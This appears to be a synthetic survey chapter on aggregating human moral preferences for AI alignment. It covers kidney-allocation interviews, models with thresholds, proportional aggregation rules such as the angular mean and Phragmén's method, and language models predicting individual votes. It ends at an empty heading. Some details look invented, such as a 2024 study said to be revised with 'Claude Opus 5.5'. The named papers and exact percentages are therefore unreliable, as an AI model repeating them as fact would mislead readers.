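Two of the three pairs in the interviews came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, which found that many people wavered on them. The interviews suggest that even a settled preference may not fit a linear utility. Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight cannot represent.

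One participant counted dependents only as present or absent, reasoning that the suffering of a child who loses a parent is enormous whether or not there is a second child. A linear model has to give the second dependent as much value as the first. Another participant put more weight on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Others thought children should count only if they were young.

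A fourth way of deciding causes more trouble. One participant looked first at the years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of four years or less:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 17 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 2 |

A participant following this rule chooses Y over X and Z over Y, because the years in each pair are close and the choice then depends on the number of dependents. But the participant chooses X over Z, because a difference of six years is not close. These preferences form a cycle within one person, like the majority cycles among several voters. No model that gives each patient a score can reproduce all three choices, and the participant has no ranking of the three patients for a voting rule to use.

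When the interviewers described several ways of deciding, many people said that adding up weighted features best matched what they did or were trying to do. But none of them could give exact weights, and the reasons they had given for particular choices often fit other rules better.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can learn such rules. It first transforms each feature and then adds up the results:

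Pr(x over z) = σ( Σ [h_i(x_i) − h_i(z_i)] ),

where σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model and h_i is a curve or step function for feature i. If every h_i is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. For dependents, h_i could jump between zero and one and then stay flat. A more flexible version lets the curve for one feature depend on the value of another. But each patient still gets a score, so the cycle remains out of reach.

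The researchers compared the models on the data from Boerstler and colleagues and on simulated people who followed rules like those in the interviews:

| Test data | Linear model | Model with learned curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, first study | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 40 people, second study | 89% | 90% | 79% |
| 5 simulated rule-followers | 85% | 89% | 82% |

For real people, the curves hardly improved the predictions. One reason may be that the ceiling left little room to improve. Another is that most randomly generated patients differ in several ways, so a model can pick the right one even if it gets the shape of one feature wrong. It is more likely to fail when the decision depends on a single difference, such as a second dependent.

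Cousins and colleagues describe one participant for whom the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A linear model cannot represent that last condition. Still, the detailed model predicted 78 percent of this person's answers and the linear model 76 percent, a difference well within the variation between test runs. The detailed model may describe the participant's reasoning correctly, but these predictions are little evidence that it does. The participant would have to say whether it does, as with the Pittsburgh director who preferred a hand-written rule.

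### Several values in one person

Even a score with curves assumes that a person's values can always offset one another. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) drops this assumption. It models one person as holding several priorities, such as saving the most years of life and protecting families, and keeps the evidence for each option separate. Let s⁺ be the weighted total of the priorities that favor patient x, and s⁻ the total for patient z. A linear model uses only the difference, s⁺ − s⁻.

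Suppose a person weighs years of life and dependents equally, at 0.5 each, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. If x is ahead by 0.8 on years and behind by 0.8 on dependents, s⁺ and s⁻ are both 0.4. If x is ahead by 0.02 on years and behind by 0.02 on dependents, both are 0.01. The linear model predicts a 50 percent chance of choosing x in either case, even though the person is torn in the first and indifferent in the second.

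Keswani and colleagues asked one interviewee to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life and a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20. The interviewee chose the patient with the dependent but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would record the same answer from someone who found the choice trivial.

Flanigan and Si reread the 20 interview transcripts and found signs of indecision in 18 of them, whereas Keswani and colleagues had described only six people as uncertain. The higher count includes hedging and back-and-forth reasoning, which are natural when an interviewer asks someone to think aloud, so it probably overstates how many people could not decide.

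Surveys could let people say they cannot decide. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, this option made learning much faster. With fairly wide ranges of indecision, the total error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose (the maximum possible error is 2). But the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

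Some values can't be expressed by answering pairwise questions. Suppose a charity has two donations and two pantries, a and b, and a participant wants each pantry to get one donation. If the survey asks about each donation separately, this value gives no reason to choose either pantry, because the right answer depends on where the other donation goes. If the participant also slightly prefers pantry a, where a relative eats, the answers will reveal only that preference, and a model fitted to them will send both donations to a.

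Flanigan and Si proved that no number of such questions can reveal how much weight the person gives to equality in a case like this. The proof assumes that people who answer an isolated question treat all possible decisions elsewhere alike.

Answers can also be misleading. The participant might want 55 percent of the donations to go to a and 45 percent to b. With two donations, giving one to each comes closest to that split. If the other donation goes to b, sending this one to a improves the balance by 0.6 on the measure that Flanigan and Si use. If the other goes to a, sending this one to b improves it by 0.4. A participant who gives both possibilities equal weight will therefore answer "a" to both questions, and the fitted model will again give b no donations.

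The Pittsburgh system partly avoided this problem because its features included past donations, which let participants favor taking turns. If a kidney survey describes only two patients, participants cannot express a preference such as giving every blood type a fair chance over the year.

### When errors cancel in a large group

Individual mistakes may matter less once a system combines many people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it always holds. Patient A received 53 percent of the answers on the second hard pair in the table, and Boerstler and colleagues argue that such a small lead is uncertain when people change their answers so often.

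If the 52 participants each answered that question once, wavering alone would give B a majority about 19 percent of the time and produce a tie another 14 percent of the time. With 5,200 people in the same proportions, A would practically always win. The reply therefore works well for independent wavering in a large group, but independent prediction errors can still overturn a narrow majority among rankings, as in the example of the 54 and the 46 voters.

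It works less well if people resolve hard choices in a systematic way. Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to answer even when they were undecided, and measured how much utility the resulting decisions lost:

| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

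Coin tosses made the estimated weights less precise without biasing them, whereas participants who favored patients similar to themselves biased the weights toward their own characteristics. These biases could offset one another in a varied group, but they would add up in a group of mostly young, childless people, and recruiting more such people would not reduce the bias.

A poorly chosen model can have the same effect. Suppose everyone gives a patient two points for having any dependents and one point for every ten years of life gained. A linear model cannot represent the jump from none to one. The straight line that best fits the values for zero, one and two dependents adds one point per dependent. Now compare these two patients:

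| | True score | Score under the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 dependents, gains 10 years | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B: 1 dependent, gains 15 years | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

Every model ranks A above B, even though everyone would choose B. The models would be unanimous with 20 participants or a million, so no voting rule that respects unanimous rankings could correct the result.

Real groups are more mixed. Three of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. If 15 percent of voters did so and the models got all of their votes wrong on such a pair, a 60 to 40 majority for B would become a 45 to 55 minority. Errors in the opposite direction could offset this, but only if enough people valued a second dependent more than the first.

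Designers can look for shared errors by holding back some questions and comparing the predicted vote on them with the actual one. On the pair where Borda and the majority disagreed, Freedman and colleagues' pooled model overestimated the 70-year-old's share of the vote by 18 percentage points. With 289 people, chance would typically move that share by about three points, so most of the gap must come from the model.

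## A minority under averaging, and rules that give it a proportional share

Even if every model represented its person perfectly, people would still disagree, and a system that makes thousands of decisions could decide against the same people nearly every time. *Proportionality* requires that a group's share of wins in disputed decisions match its share of the voters. For example, a group with 30 percent of the voters should win 30 percent of the disputed decisions.

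Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested parameter averaging, the method of the Moral Machine system, against this standard. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same weights and reports them directly, so learning errors play no part. They reached four results:

- Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes.
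- The shortfall grows as the groups' priorities move further apart.
- If the groups can misreport their weights, there may be no stable outcome.
- If there is a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

### Two groups and the angle between them

Suppose the possible outcomes of a car crash differ in only two features: how well they protect the car's passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and how well they protect people who were obeying the traffic signals. A 70 percent majority cares only about the first feature and has weights (1, 0), while the other 30 percent care only about the second and have weights (0, 1).

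We can draw each list of weights as an arrow from the origin. The two arrows have length 1 and meet at a right angle. Only an arrow's direction affects which outcome its group prefers, because doubling all the weights doubles every score. Giving every arrow the same length also keeps very consistent people from dominating the average.

To compare outcomes x and y, let z = x − y. A group with weights θ prefers x if θ · z is positive, that is, if z points within 90 degrees of the group's arrow. Feffer and colleagues assume that z is equally likely to point in any direction. If the angle between the two groups' arrows is φ degrees, the groups disagree when z falls in either of two wedges on opposite sides of the circle, each φ degrees wide. They therefore disagree on a fraction φ/180 of decisions, or half when the arrows are at a right angle.

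The average of the two arrows points between them, at an angle ψ from the majority's arrow. By the same reasoning, the system goes against the majority in a fraction ψ/180 of decisions. The minority wins all of these, because the average never goes against a preference that both groups share. The minority therefore wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputes.

If the majority's and minority's arrows are at a right angle, the average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). This arrow is 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of the disputes.

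Now suppose the minority mainly wants to protect pedestrians and cares somewhat less about the signals, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5). The angle is now 150 degrees. The average is (0.44, 0.15), which is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority's share falls to 12.5 percent. For a minority with a share α of the population, the general formula is

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

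| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes won by a 30 percent minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The shortfall has a geometric cause. The average lies on the straight line between the tips of the two arrows, 30 percent of the way from the majority's tip to the minority's. The middle of this line is closer to the origin than its ends are, so a segment near the middle covers a wider angle than an equally long segment near an end. The first 30 percent of the line therefore covers less than 30 percent of the angle. As the arrows move apart, the line passes closer to the origin and the shortfall grows.

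The calculation also works with 23 features, because any two arrows lie in a common plane. Its other assumptions are less realistic, since members of a real group don't all have the same preferences, and some combinations of features come up far more often than others.

A separate vote on each pair of outcomes would leave the minority even worse off, because the majority would win every dispute by 70 to 30. Averaging lets the minority win when the gap between its scores for the two outcomes is more than 7/3 times the majority's gap. So if people report honestly, "tyranny of the majority" is a better description of majority rule than of averaging.

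### When the groups misreport their weights

The majority can do better by lying. Suppose the minority honestly reports (0, 1), and the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to harm people who obey the signals. The average is (0.63, 0), which points in the same direction as the majority's true weights, so the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can cancel out the minority in this way whatever the minority reports.

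The minority has much less power to shift the average by lying. It can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most an angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), which is 25.4 degrees for a 30 percent minority. If the majority is honest, the minority's best lie raises its share of disputes from 26 to 28 percent in the first example and from 12.5 to 17 percent in the second. The majority's false report in the first example is exactly 25.4 degrees off its true weights, so the minority can at most turn the average back to those weights.

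Neither group can then gain by changing its report alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In every such equilibrium, the majority wins all the disputes, because otherwise it could get a better result by changing its report.

For a 30 percent minority, a stable outcome exists only if the angle between the groups is less than about 154.6 degrees. At 160 degrees, a majority that expects the minority to pull the average one way turns its report 25.4 degrees the other way. The minority can then reverse its pull and move the average further in the direction of the majority's false report. This leaves the average 149 degrees from the minority's true arrow instead of 160, a small gain. The majority corrects for this, the minority switches back, and the cycle never ends. For a 45 percent minority, the instability starts at about 125 degrees.

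The result shows that people have a reason to lie about their preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone has. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group wouldn't have to conspire, because each person only needs to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. But people in the systems described so far compared options instead of reporting weights, so to lie they would have to keep answering as if they had someone else's priorities. This would be easier on an anonymous public website than in Pittsburgh, where a researcher went through each participant's models with them.

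### Medians and random dictatorship

Feffer and colleagues considered two other ways of combining the weights. One takes the median of each weight, which removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate. But if 70 percent of people report the same weight, that weight is the median, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

The other is random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn person decides, much as in Freedman's kidney exchange. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the system draws that person, and a lie would then lead to a decision they like less. If the system draws a new person for each decision, a 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of the disputes on average, whatever the angle. If it draws one person and uses their weights from then on, the minority has a 30 percent chance of winning every dispute and a 70 percent chance of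 winning none.

Economists have known about random dictatorship for decades and have mostly found it unattractive, because it leaves a great deal to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Feffer and colleagues cite a doubt about whether one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions," and they think the ethics of self-driving cars may be such a decision.

### A fixed rule that gives the minority 30 percent

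In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose the *angular mean* as a single list of weights that treats every group proportionally. It is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to the voters' arrows, with each group counted according to its size, just as the ordinary mean of several points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

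With two groups, this means choosing ψ to minimize

0.7ψ² + 0.3(φ − ψ)².

The minimum is where 0.7ψ = 0.3(φ − ψ), so ψ = 0.3φ. The angular mean is therefore 27 degrees from the majority's arrow when the groups are 90 degrees apart, and 45 degrees when they are 150 degrees apart. In both cases the minority wins exactly 30 percent of the disputes. Averaging would give the same directions only if it counted the minority as 34 percent of the population in the first case and 42 percent in the second.

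Random dictatorship also gives the minority 30 percent, but the whole population gets much less of what it wants. The last two columns of this table show this by averaging, across the population, how much better the chosen outcome scores than the rejected one, and comparing that average with the best any method could achieve.

| Method | Minority's share of disputes, 90° | Minority's share of disputes, 150° | Gain in average score, 90° | Gain in average score, 150° |
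|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 26% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Angular mean | 30% | 30% | 99.8% | 90% |
| Random dictatorship, new draw each time | 30% | 30% | 76% | 47% |
| Majority vote or median | 0% | 0% | 92% | 95% |

The angular mean does better than random dictatorship because the minority wins disputes where its score gap is large compared with the majority's, whereas a random dictator imposes weak preferences as readily as strong ones. The score columns depend on the assumption that different people's scores are comparable, which is as doubtful here as it was for averaging.

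A less obvious drawback of the angular mean is that, in the 150-degree case, it makes obeying the signals relatively more important than either group thinks it is. Its weights are (0.71, 0.71), so obeying the signals counts as much as protecting passengers. The majority gave the signals no weight, and the minority cared more about pedestrians than about the signals.

The problem is worst if the groups directly oppose each other, with the majority caring only about passengers and the minority only about pedestrians. The angular mean is then either (0.59, 0.81) or (0.59, −0.81), and the tie has to be broken arbitrarily. Both put the most weight on the signals, which neither group cares about. The car would divide the disputes 70 to 30 by favoring people who obey the signals or people who ignore them, depending on how the tie was broken.

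### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem by Baharav and colleagues applies to any number of groups and features. It shows that a group with a share α of the population agrees, on average, with at least a fraction α of the pairwise comparisons in the system's rankings. The theorem assumes that no direction is more likely than any other.

Two arrows φ degrees apart agree on a fraction 1 − φ/180 of comparisons, so the proof has to show that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees from the arrow of a group with share α. For a 30 percent group, this limit is 126 degrees. If the angular mean were further away than that, turning it 108 degrees (α × 360) directly away from the group would bring it around the circle to the group's other side, closer than before. Baharav and colleagues show that this turn would lower the total of the squared angles, even counting the other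 groups. This is impossible because the angular mean already has the lowest possible total, so it must be within the limit.

This guarantee is weaker than proportionality because it also counts comparisons on which everyone agrees. When the two groups are at a right angle, they agree half the time, so the minority would get more than its 30 percent even if it lost every dispute. Ordinary averaging meets the guarantee at 90 degrees, where the minority agrees with 63 percent of all decisions, but narrowly misses it at 150 degrees, where the minority agrees with 27 percent. With two groups, the angular mean also gives the minority a proportional share of the disputes, as the calculation above shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular share of disputes when there are more than two groups.

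The guarantee also applies to whole rankings, averaged over many decisions. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed list of weights can guarantee every group its share within each batch of alternatives, although the shortfall shrinks as the batches grow. Large batches don't help much if only one alternative can win. A food charity may rank hundreds of pantries for a donation that only one can receive. A group could agree with 30 percent of the comparisons in such rankings even if its first choice never wins.

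Baharav and colleagues treat the voters' weights as known. If people report their own weights, voters can still gain by lying. In the right-angle example, if the minority reports honestly, the majority could rotate its report 39 degrees from its true weights, away from the minority's, and the angular mean would then match the majority's true weights.

### Real participants agreed more than the examples suggest

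To see how much the choice of rule matters in practice, Baharav and colleagues fitted models to existing data from the Moral Machine, the larger kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, and the food donation study.

| | Moral Machine | Kidney survey | Food donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 137 countries | 404 people | 19 people |
| Average angle between two models | 21° | 57° | 62° |
| Angle between the ordinary and angular means | 0.03° | 1.2° | 1.1° |

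Two arrows 1.2 degrees apart give different results on only about one comparison in 150, so switching from the ordinary mean to the angular mean would have changed almost nothing if the participants, features and models had stayed the same. The Moral Machine figure probably understates the disagreement, because pooling all the answers from a country hides disagreement within it.

Under every rule that Baharav and colleagues tested, each participant agreed with the rule's choice in far more than their proportional share of the comparisons. But one person's share among 404 is only a quarter of a percent. Under the angular mean, the worst-off person in the kidney data got about 135 times this share, which still means agreeing with only a third of the choices, while coin tosses would have matched their views half the time.

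Baharav and colleagues then increased the disagreement by keeping only the two features that divided each group most. In the kidney data, these were past alcoholism and criminal record. They also tested *Proportional Sequential Borda*, a rule that Lederer introduced in 2025. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces the weight of each voter in proportion to how much they contributed to that win, and repeats the process for each lower place. This table shows what the worst-off participant (or country) received, as a multiple of its proportional share:

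| Two-feature data | Averaging | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney survey | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

Averaging failed the test twice, while the angular mean always passed. Borda, which was applied separately to each batch of ten alternatives, did better than the angular mean on two of the three data sets. But when the researchers selected subsets of voters who fell into a few sharply opposed camps, Borda did about as badly as averaging, while the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda gave everyone well over their share.

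A voter can pass the test and still lose nearly every comparison. In the two-feature kidney data, one person got 3.3 times their proportional share, but this meant the outcome matched their preference in less than 1 percent of comparisons. That person presumably disagreed with most other people on nearly everything, and a proportional say for one voter in 404 can't help them much.

### Compensating voters for past losses

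A system can keep track of which voters have been losing, rather than look for better fixed weights. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. In their setting, the same voters face a series of decisions and approve one or more alternatives in each.

One of these rules is based on a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision carries a load of 1, which the voters who approve of it share. The rule tracks each voter's total load and chooses the alternative whose load can be divided so that the highest total among the voters sharing it is as low as possible.

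Suppose seven voters always disagree with the other three. Each win for the majority adds 1/7 to the total of each of its members, and each win for the minority adds 1/3 to the total of each of its members. The majority wins the first two decisions, which brings its members' totals to 2/7, or about 0.29. A third win would raise them to 0.43, while a first win for the minority would raise its members' totals to only 0.33, so the minority wins the third decision. It also wins the sixth and either the ninth or the tenth, which makes three out of ten.

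Chandak and colleagues prove a general guarantee for this rule. For example, if 30 percent of the voters share an approved alternative in half of the decisions, at least 15 percent of all decisions, up to rounding, will go to an alternative that at least one of those voters approves. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. Two other rules give stronger guarantees in some respects but require more information. The Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter a budget, requires the total number of decisions. In the example with ten voters, the majority would win the first seven decisions and the minority the last three. Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's preferences about all the decisions before any of them is made.

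Chandak and colleagues also tested these rules on the Moral Machine data, using models of 197 countries as the voters. Randomly generated dilemmas produced little disagreement, so they constructed 100 decisions on which the countries' models disagreed strongly. Each decision had 100 alternatives, and each model approved only its favorite. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. It made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84 percent of the decisions, so representing countries equally in the training data did not give each one a proportional say. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. Chandak and colleagues caution that these results don't show such models are ready to make moral decisions.

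Rules that compensate losers also have weaknesses. Voters can gain by hiding their approval of an alternative that is going to win anyway, because they then keep more influence over later decisions. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule of this kind can prevent all such manipulation. Random dictatorship avoids the problem, but only by using chance. The order of the decisions matters too. In the example with ten voters, someone who controlled the schedule could put a trivial case third and a vital one fourth.

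These rules count all wins equally, however much a decision matters to the people who lose it. They also require every decision to update a shared record, which is practical for a food charity but much harder for a million separate cars.

### Whether to divide moral disputes proportionally

Proportional shares seem fair for decisions like those in Pittsburgh. If two pantries can both use the bread, neither choice is wrong, and people disagree only about how to weigh a short drive against greater need. Letting 70 percent of participants settle every such case would be hard to defend to the other 30 percent, who gave just as much of their time. The stakes in each case are small, and there are enough cases for each group to decide a proportional share.

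Proportional division often satisfies neither side of a moral disagreement, because each side has a view about how to treat every case. Suppose 70 percent of people think it wrong to hold a criminal record against a kidney patient, and 30 percent think patients with a record should come last. If the system decides 70 percent of the disputed cases the majority's way and 30 percent the minority's way, some patients will miss out on a kidney because of their record. The majority believes this wrongs those patients, and would still find it unacceptable even though it happens in only 30 percent of the disputed cases. The minority objects in the same way to how the system decides the other 70 percent.

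A rule that compensates the minority for past losses is also fair to voters rather than to patients, who bear the consequences. It could give a kidney to one patient on Monday and refuse one to an identical patient on Tuesday because it was the minority's turn. The second patient would be right to object that other people's wins and losses have nothing to do with the patient's own case. A random dictator could also treat the two patients differently, but both would have had the same chance beforehand.

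The angular mean avoids this problem because it uses the same weights every time, so it always decides identical comparisons in the same way. Baharav and colleagues value this consistency and regard the loss of proportionality as the tradeoff. But consistency is a weak defense if the weights are a compromise that nobody believes in, such as the one that made traffic signals decisive when neither group cared about them.

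Chandak and colleagues suggest also using proportional rules with moral theories, instead of people, as the voters. Someone unsure which theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has seats in proportion to how probable it seems, an idea they credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This makes some sense across different issues, because a theory with 30 percent of the seats could prevail on the questions that are most important according to that theory. It looks much worse on a single repeated question, because a doctor who is 70 percent sure that deceiving patients is wrong should not deceive 30 percent of them.

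One way to separate the two kinds of dispute is to ask people which options they find acceptable, as well as which they like best. The compensating rules can use these answers because they let voters approve several alternatives. In the example with ten voters, each voter's share would be only 1/10 for an alternative that all ten approve, compared with 1/7 for the majority's favorite, so at the start the rule would choose the alternative that all ten approve. The Moral Machine test could not show this effect because each country approved only one alternative out of 100.

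Some disputes have no option that both sides accept. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better rule alone can reconcile the two sides, and recommend also giving people a chance to debate their views. If debate fails, a proportional rule will sometimes impose a decision that most people consider wrong. Designers who find that unacceptable have to settle the question before the vote, as Germany did when it passed a law barring self-driving cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

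## Language models that stand in for individual voters

The models described so far use features that researchers chose in advance. A language model can use a view stated in words, such as the view of some people in the kidney interviews that a patient's children should count only if they are young. It can also evaluate cases that are hard to describe with numbers, such as a proposal to privatize state-owned companies.

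The simplest way to make a language model predict one person's choices is to describe the person in the prompt. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave models six facts about each voter (race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics) and asked which presidential candidate the voter would choose. The prompt can also include the person's earlier answers. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines these with a profile and instructs the model to respond as that person would. A long interview can serve the same purpose. Another method is *fine-tuning*, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on examples of people's choices.

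A participant can see how much weight a linear model gives to travel time. A language model has billions of parameters, and none is labeled as the weight for travel time. The model can write a reason for each vote, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the vote.

### Policy choices in Brazil

César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 to give citizens software agents that would help them decide on individual policies, an idea known as augmented democracy. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could serve as such agents. Their data came from a website where visitors compared proposals from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, mostly from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 pairwise choices among 67 proposals,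 an average of about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from only their personal characteristics, such as education, location and political orientation. LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, and Mistral and Falcon about 69 percent.

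The baseline was a "bundle rule," which predicts that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between a proposal of Lula's and one from outside his program, the bundle rule was right 71 percent of the time, and all six models were right at least 80 percent of the time. The bundle rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, but the models predicted those choices with 65 to 77 percent accuracy.

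The researchers measured the group result by each proposal's win rate (the share of its comparisons it won), which resembles a Borda count. They compared win rates in a random 5 percent of the participants, about 13 people, with those among all 267. The squared correlation, or R², was about 30 percent, where 100 percent would be a perfect match. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised R² to about 75 percent. For a 25 percent sample, the predictions raised it by 7 to 10 percentage points.

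With answers from thirteen people, each proposal appears in only about 13 comparisons, so chance strongly affects its win rate. A model that has learned which kinds of proposals people tend to like can reduce this noise even with little information about any one person. That is probably what happened here, since the group result hardly depended on which personal characteristics the models received. The estimates improved further when the models also learned from participants' earlier choices.

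The language models in this study are now very old. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) reprints the results and argues that an agent can extend a citizen's participation only if it represents their preferences accurately enough.

### What a model learns from an interview

A larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), measured how much difference the personal information makes. The researchers, who have since revised the paper using Claude Opus 5.5, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then had a model predict the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, without giving it those answers.

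| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with a demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Claude with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Smaller language model, fine-tuned, with both | 75.2% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

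Predictions from the demographic profile are only about one percentage point more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. The interview and the other survey answers add far more, and the best model's accuracy is within about four points of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The decision trees are as accurate as Claude, but they need other people's answers to the question they are predicting, whereas Claude could vote on a question that nobody has answered yet.

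Language models have done worse on moral choices described by a few numbers. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. They gave eight language models 20 of each person's choices and tested how well the models predicted the other 20. The models predicted 51 to 64 percent correctly, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82 percent correctly. Including the person's choices raised the accuracy of four language models and lowered that of the other four. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better, but the language models in the 2026 heart transplant study also failed to beat a linear model. For cases like these, fitted weights still seem the better choice, and they are easier to inspect.

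### When individual errors cancel

Suppose 55 percent of voters prefer x and 45 percent prefer y. If a model gets each vote wrong with a probability of 20 percent, and the errors are independent, x keeps 80 percent of its own supporters and gains 20 percent of y's:

0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53.

So x still wins. But if the model misclassifies 15 percent of x's supporters as supporters of y and makes no errors about y's supporters, x's predicted share is 0.85 × 55, or about 47 percent, and x loses.

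| | True votes | Independent 20% errors | 15% of x's supporters moved to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for x | 55% | 53% | 47% |
| Votes predicted correctly | | 80% | 92% |
| Winner | x | x | y |

The model that is right about more people picks the wrong winner. In general, if a model moves a share a of x's supporters to y and a share b of y's supporters to x, then x keeps its majority as long as

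0.55a − 0.45b < 0.05.

If all the errors go against x, misreading just over 9 percent of its supporters is enough to reverse the result.

With independent 20 percent errors, x would win only about 73 percent of the time among 100 voters, but practically always among 10,000.

The group result can be wrong even if the model's probabilities are right. Qi and colleagues give the example of a group in which 60 percent vote for one candidate and the model gives every member a 60 percent chance of voting for that candidate. The candidate gets 100 percent of the group if the system records each person's more probable vote, but 60 percent if it adds up the probabilities. In the elections they studied, this choice changed a group's total by at most 1.5 points, because the models usually gave the same answer each time.

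A group result can also look accurate because bad predictions have little effect under the voting rule. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, had language models fill in ballots for a vote on how to spend a public budget in Aarau, Switzerland. On a measure that compares pairs of projects, the models' ballots matched the voters' own only about 6 percent of the time, or 28 percent in a survey held before the vote. The winning projects matched about 70 percent on average under Phragmén's rule and the Method of Equal Shares, considerably more than under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. But Equal Shares kept 84 percent of the winners even when 80 percent of the voters were missing, because cheap projects need little support to win. A rule whose results change so little when ballots are missing will also change little when many are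 wrong, so the 70 percent match doesn't show that the models represented people well.

The choice of voters can matter more than the choice of voting rule. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), juries of 30 simulated people, each with a personalized model, voted on answers to moral questions. Each jury had moral values typical of the 16th, 20th or 21st century. In seven of nine cases, a jury chose the same answer under every voting rule tested, but juries from different centuries chose different answers to most of the questions.

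### Errors that recur within a group

Qi and colleagues looked for shared errors in survey data from 10,912 people who had voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85 percent of the votes correctly and underestimated the overall Democratic share by only 3 points. The overall error was small because the model underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men but overestimated it by 3.5 points among women, and these errors partly offset each other. In an electorate that was 80 percent male, the same errors would have made the predicted Democratic share almost 8 points too low, enough to reverse a 55 to 45 Democratic win.

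Stereotypes seem to explain much of this. When Claude received only a voter's gender, it assigned all the men to one candidate and all the women to the other. Removing gender from the full profile cut the largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points, with no significant loss of accuracy. But removing a personal characteristic can also make predictions worse. When Qi and colleagues removed race, the predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the true figure to 18.5 points too low.

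Accuracy was also uneven in the Brazilian study. All six models predicted the choices of left-wing and college-educated participants better than those of others, even after the researchers balanced the group sizes in the training data.

Asking the same model repeatedly does not remove such errors, since Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the people. Using several different models may not help much either. Li and Hai measured shared errors among open-weight language models from different developers. At the levels they found, even a very large committee of models that are each right 80 percent of the time would be wrong about 4 to 18 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because their models judged questions with correct answers instead of representing different people. But in the Brazilian study, a majority vote among the six models also did no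 better than the single models.

### The model's own views

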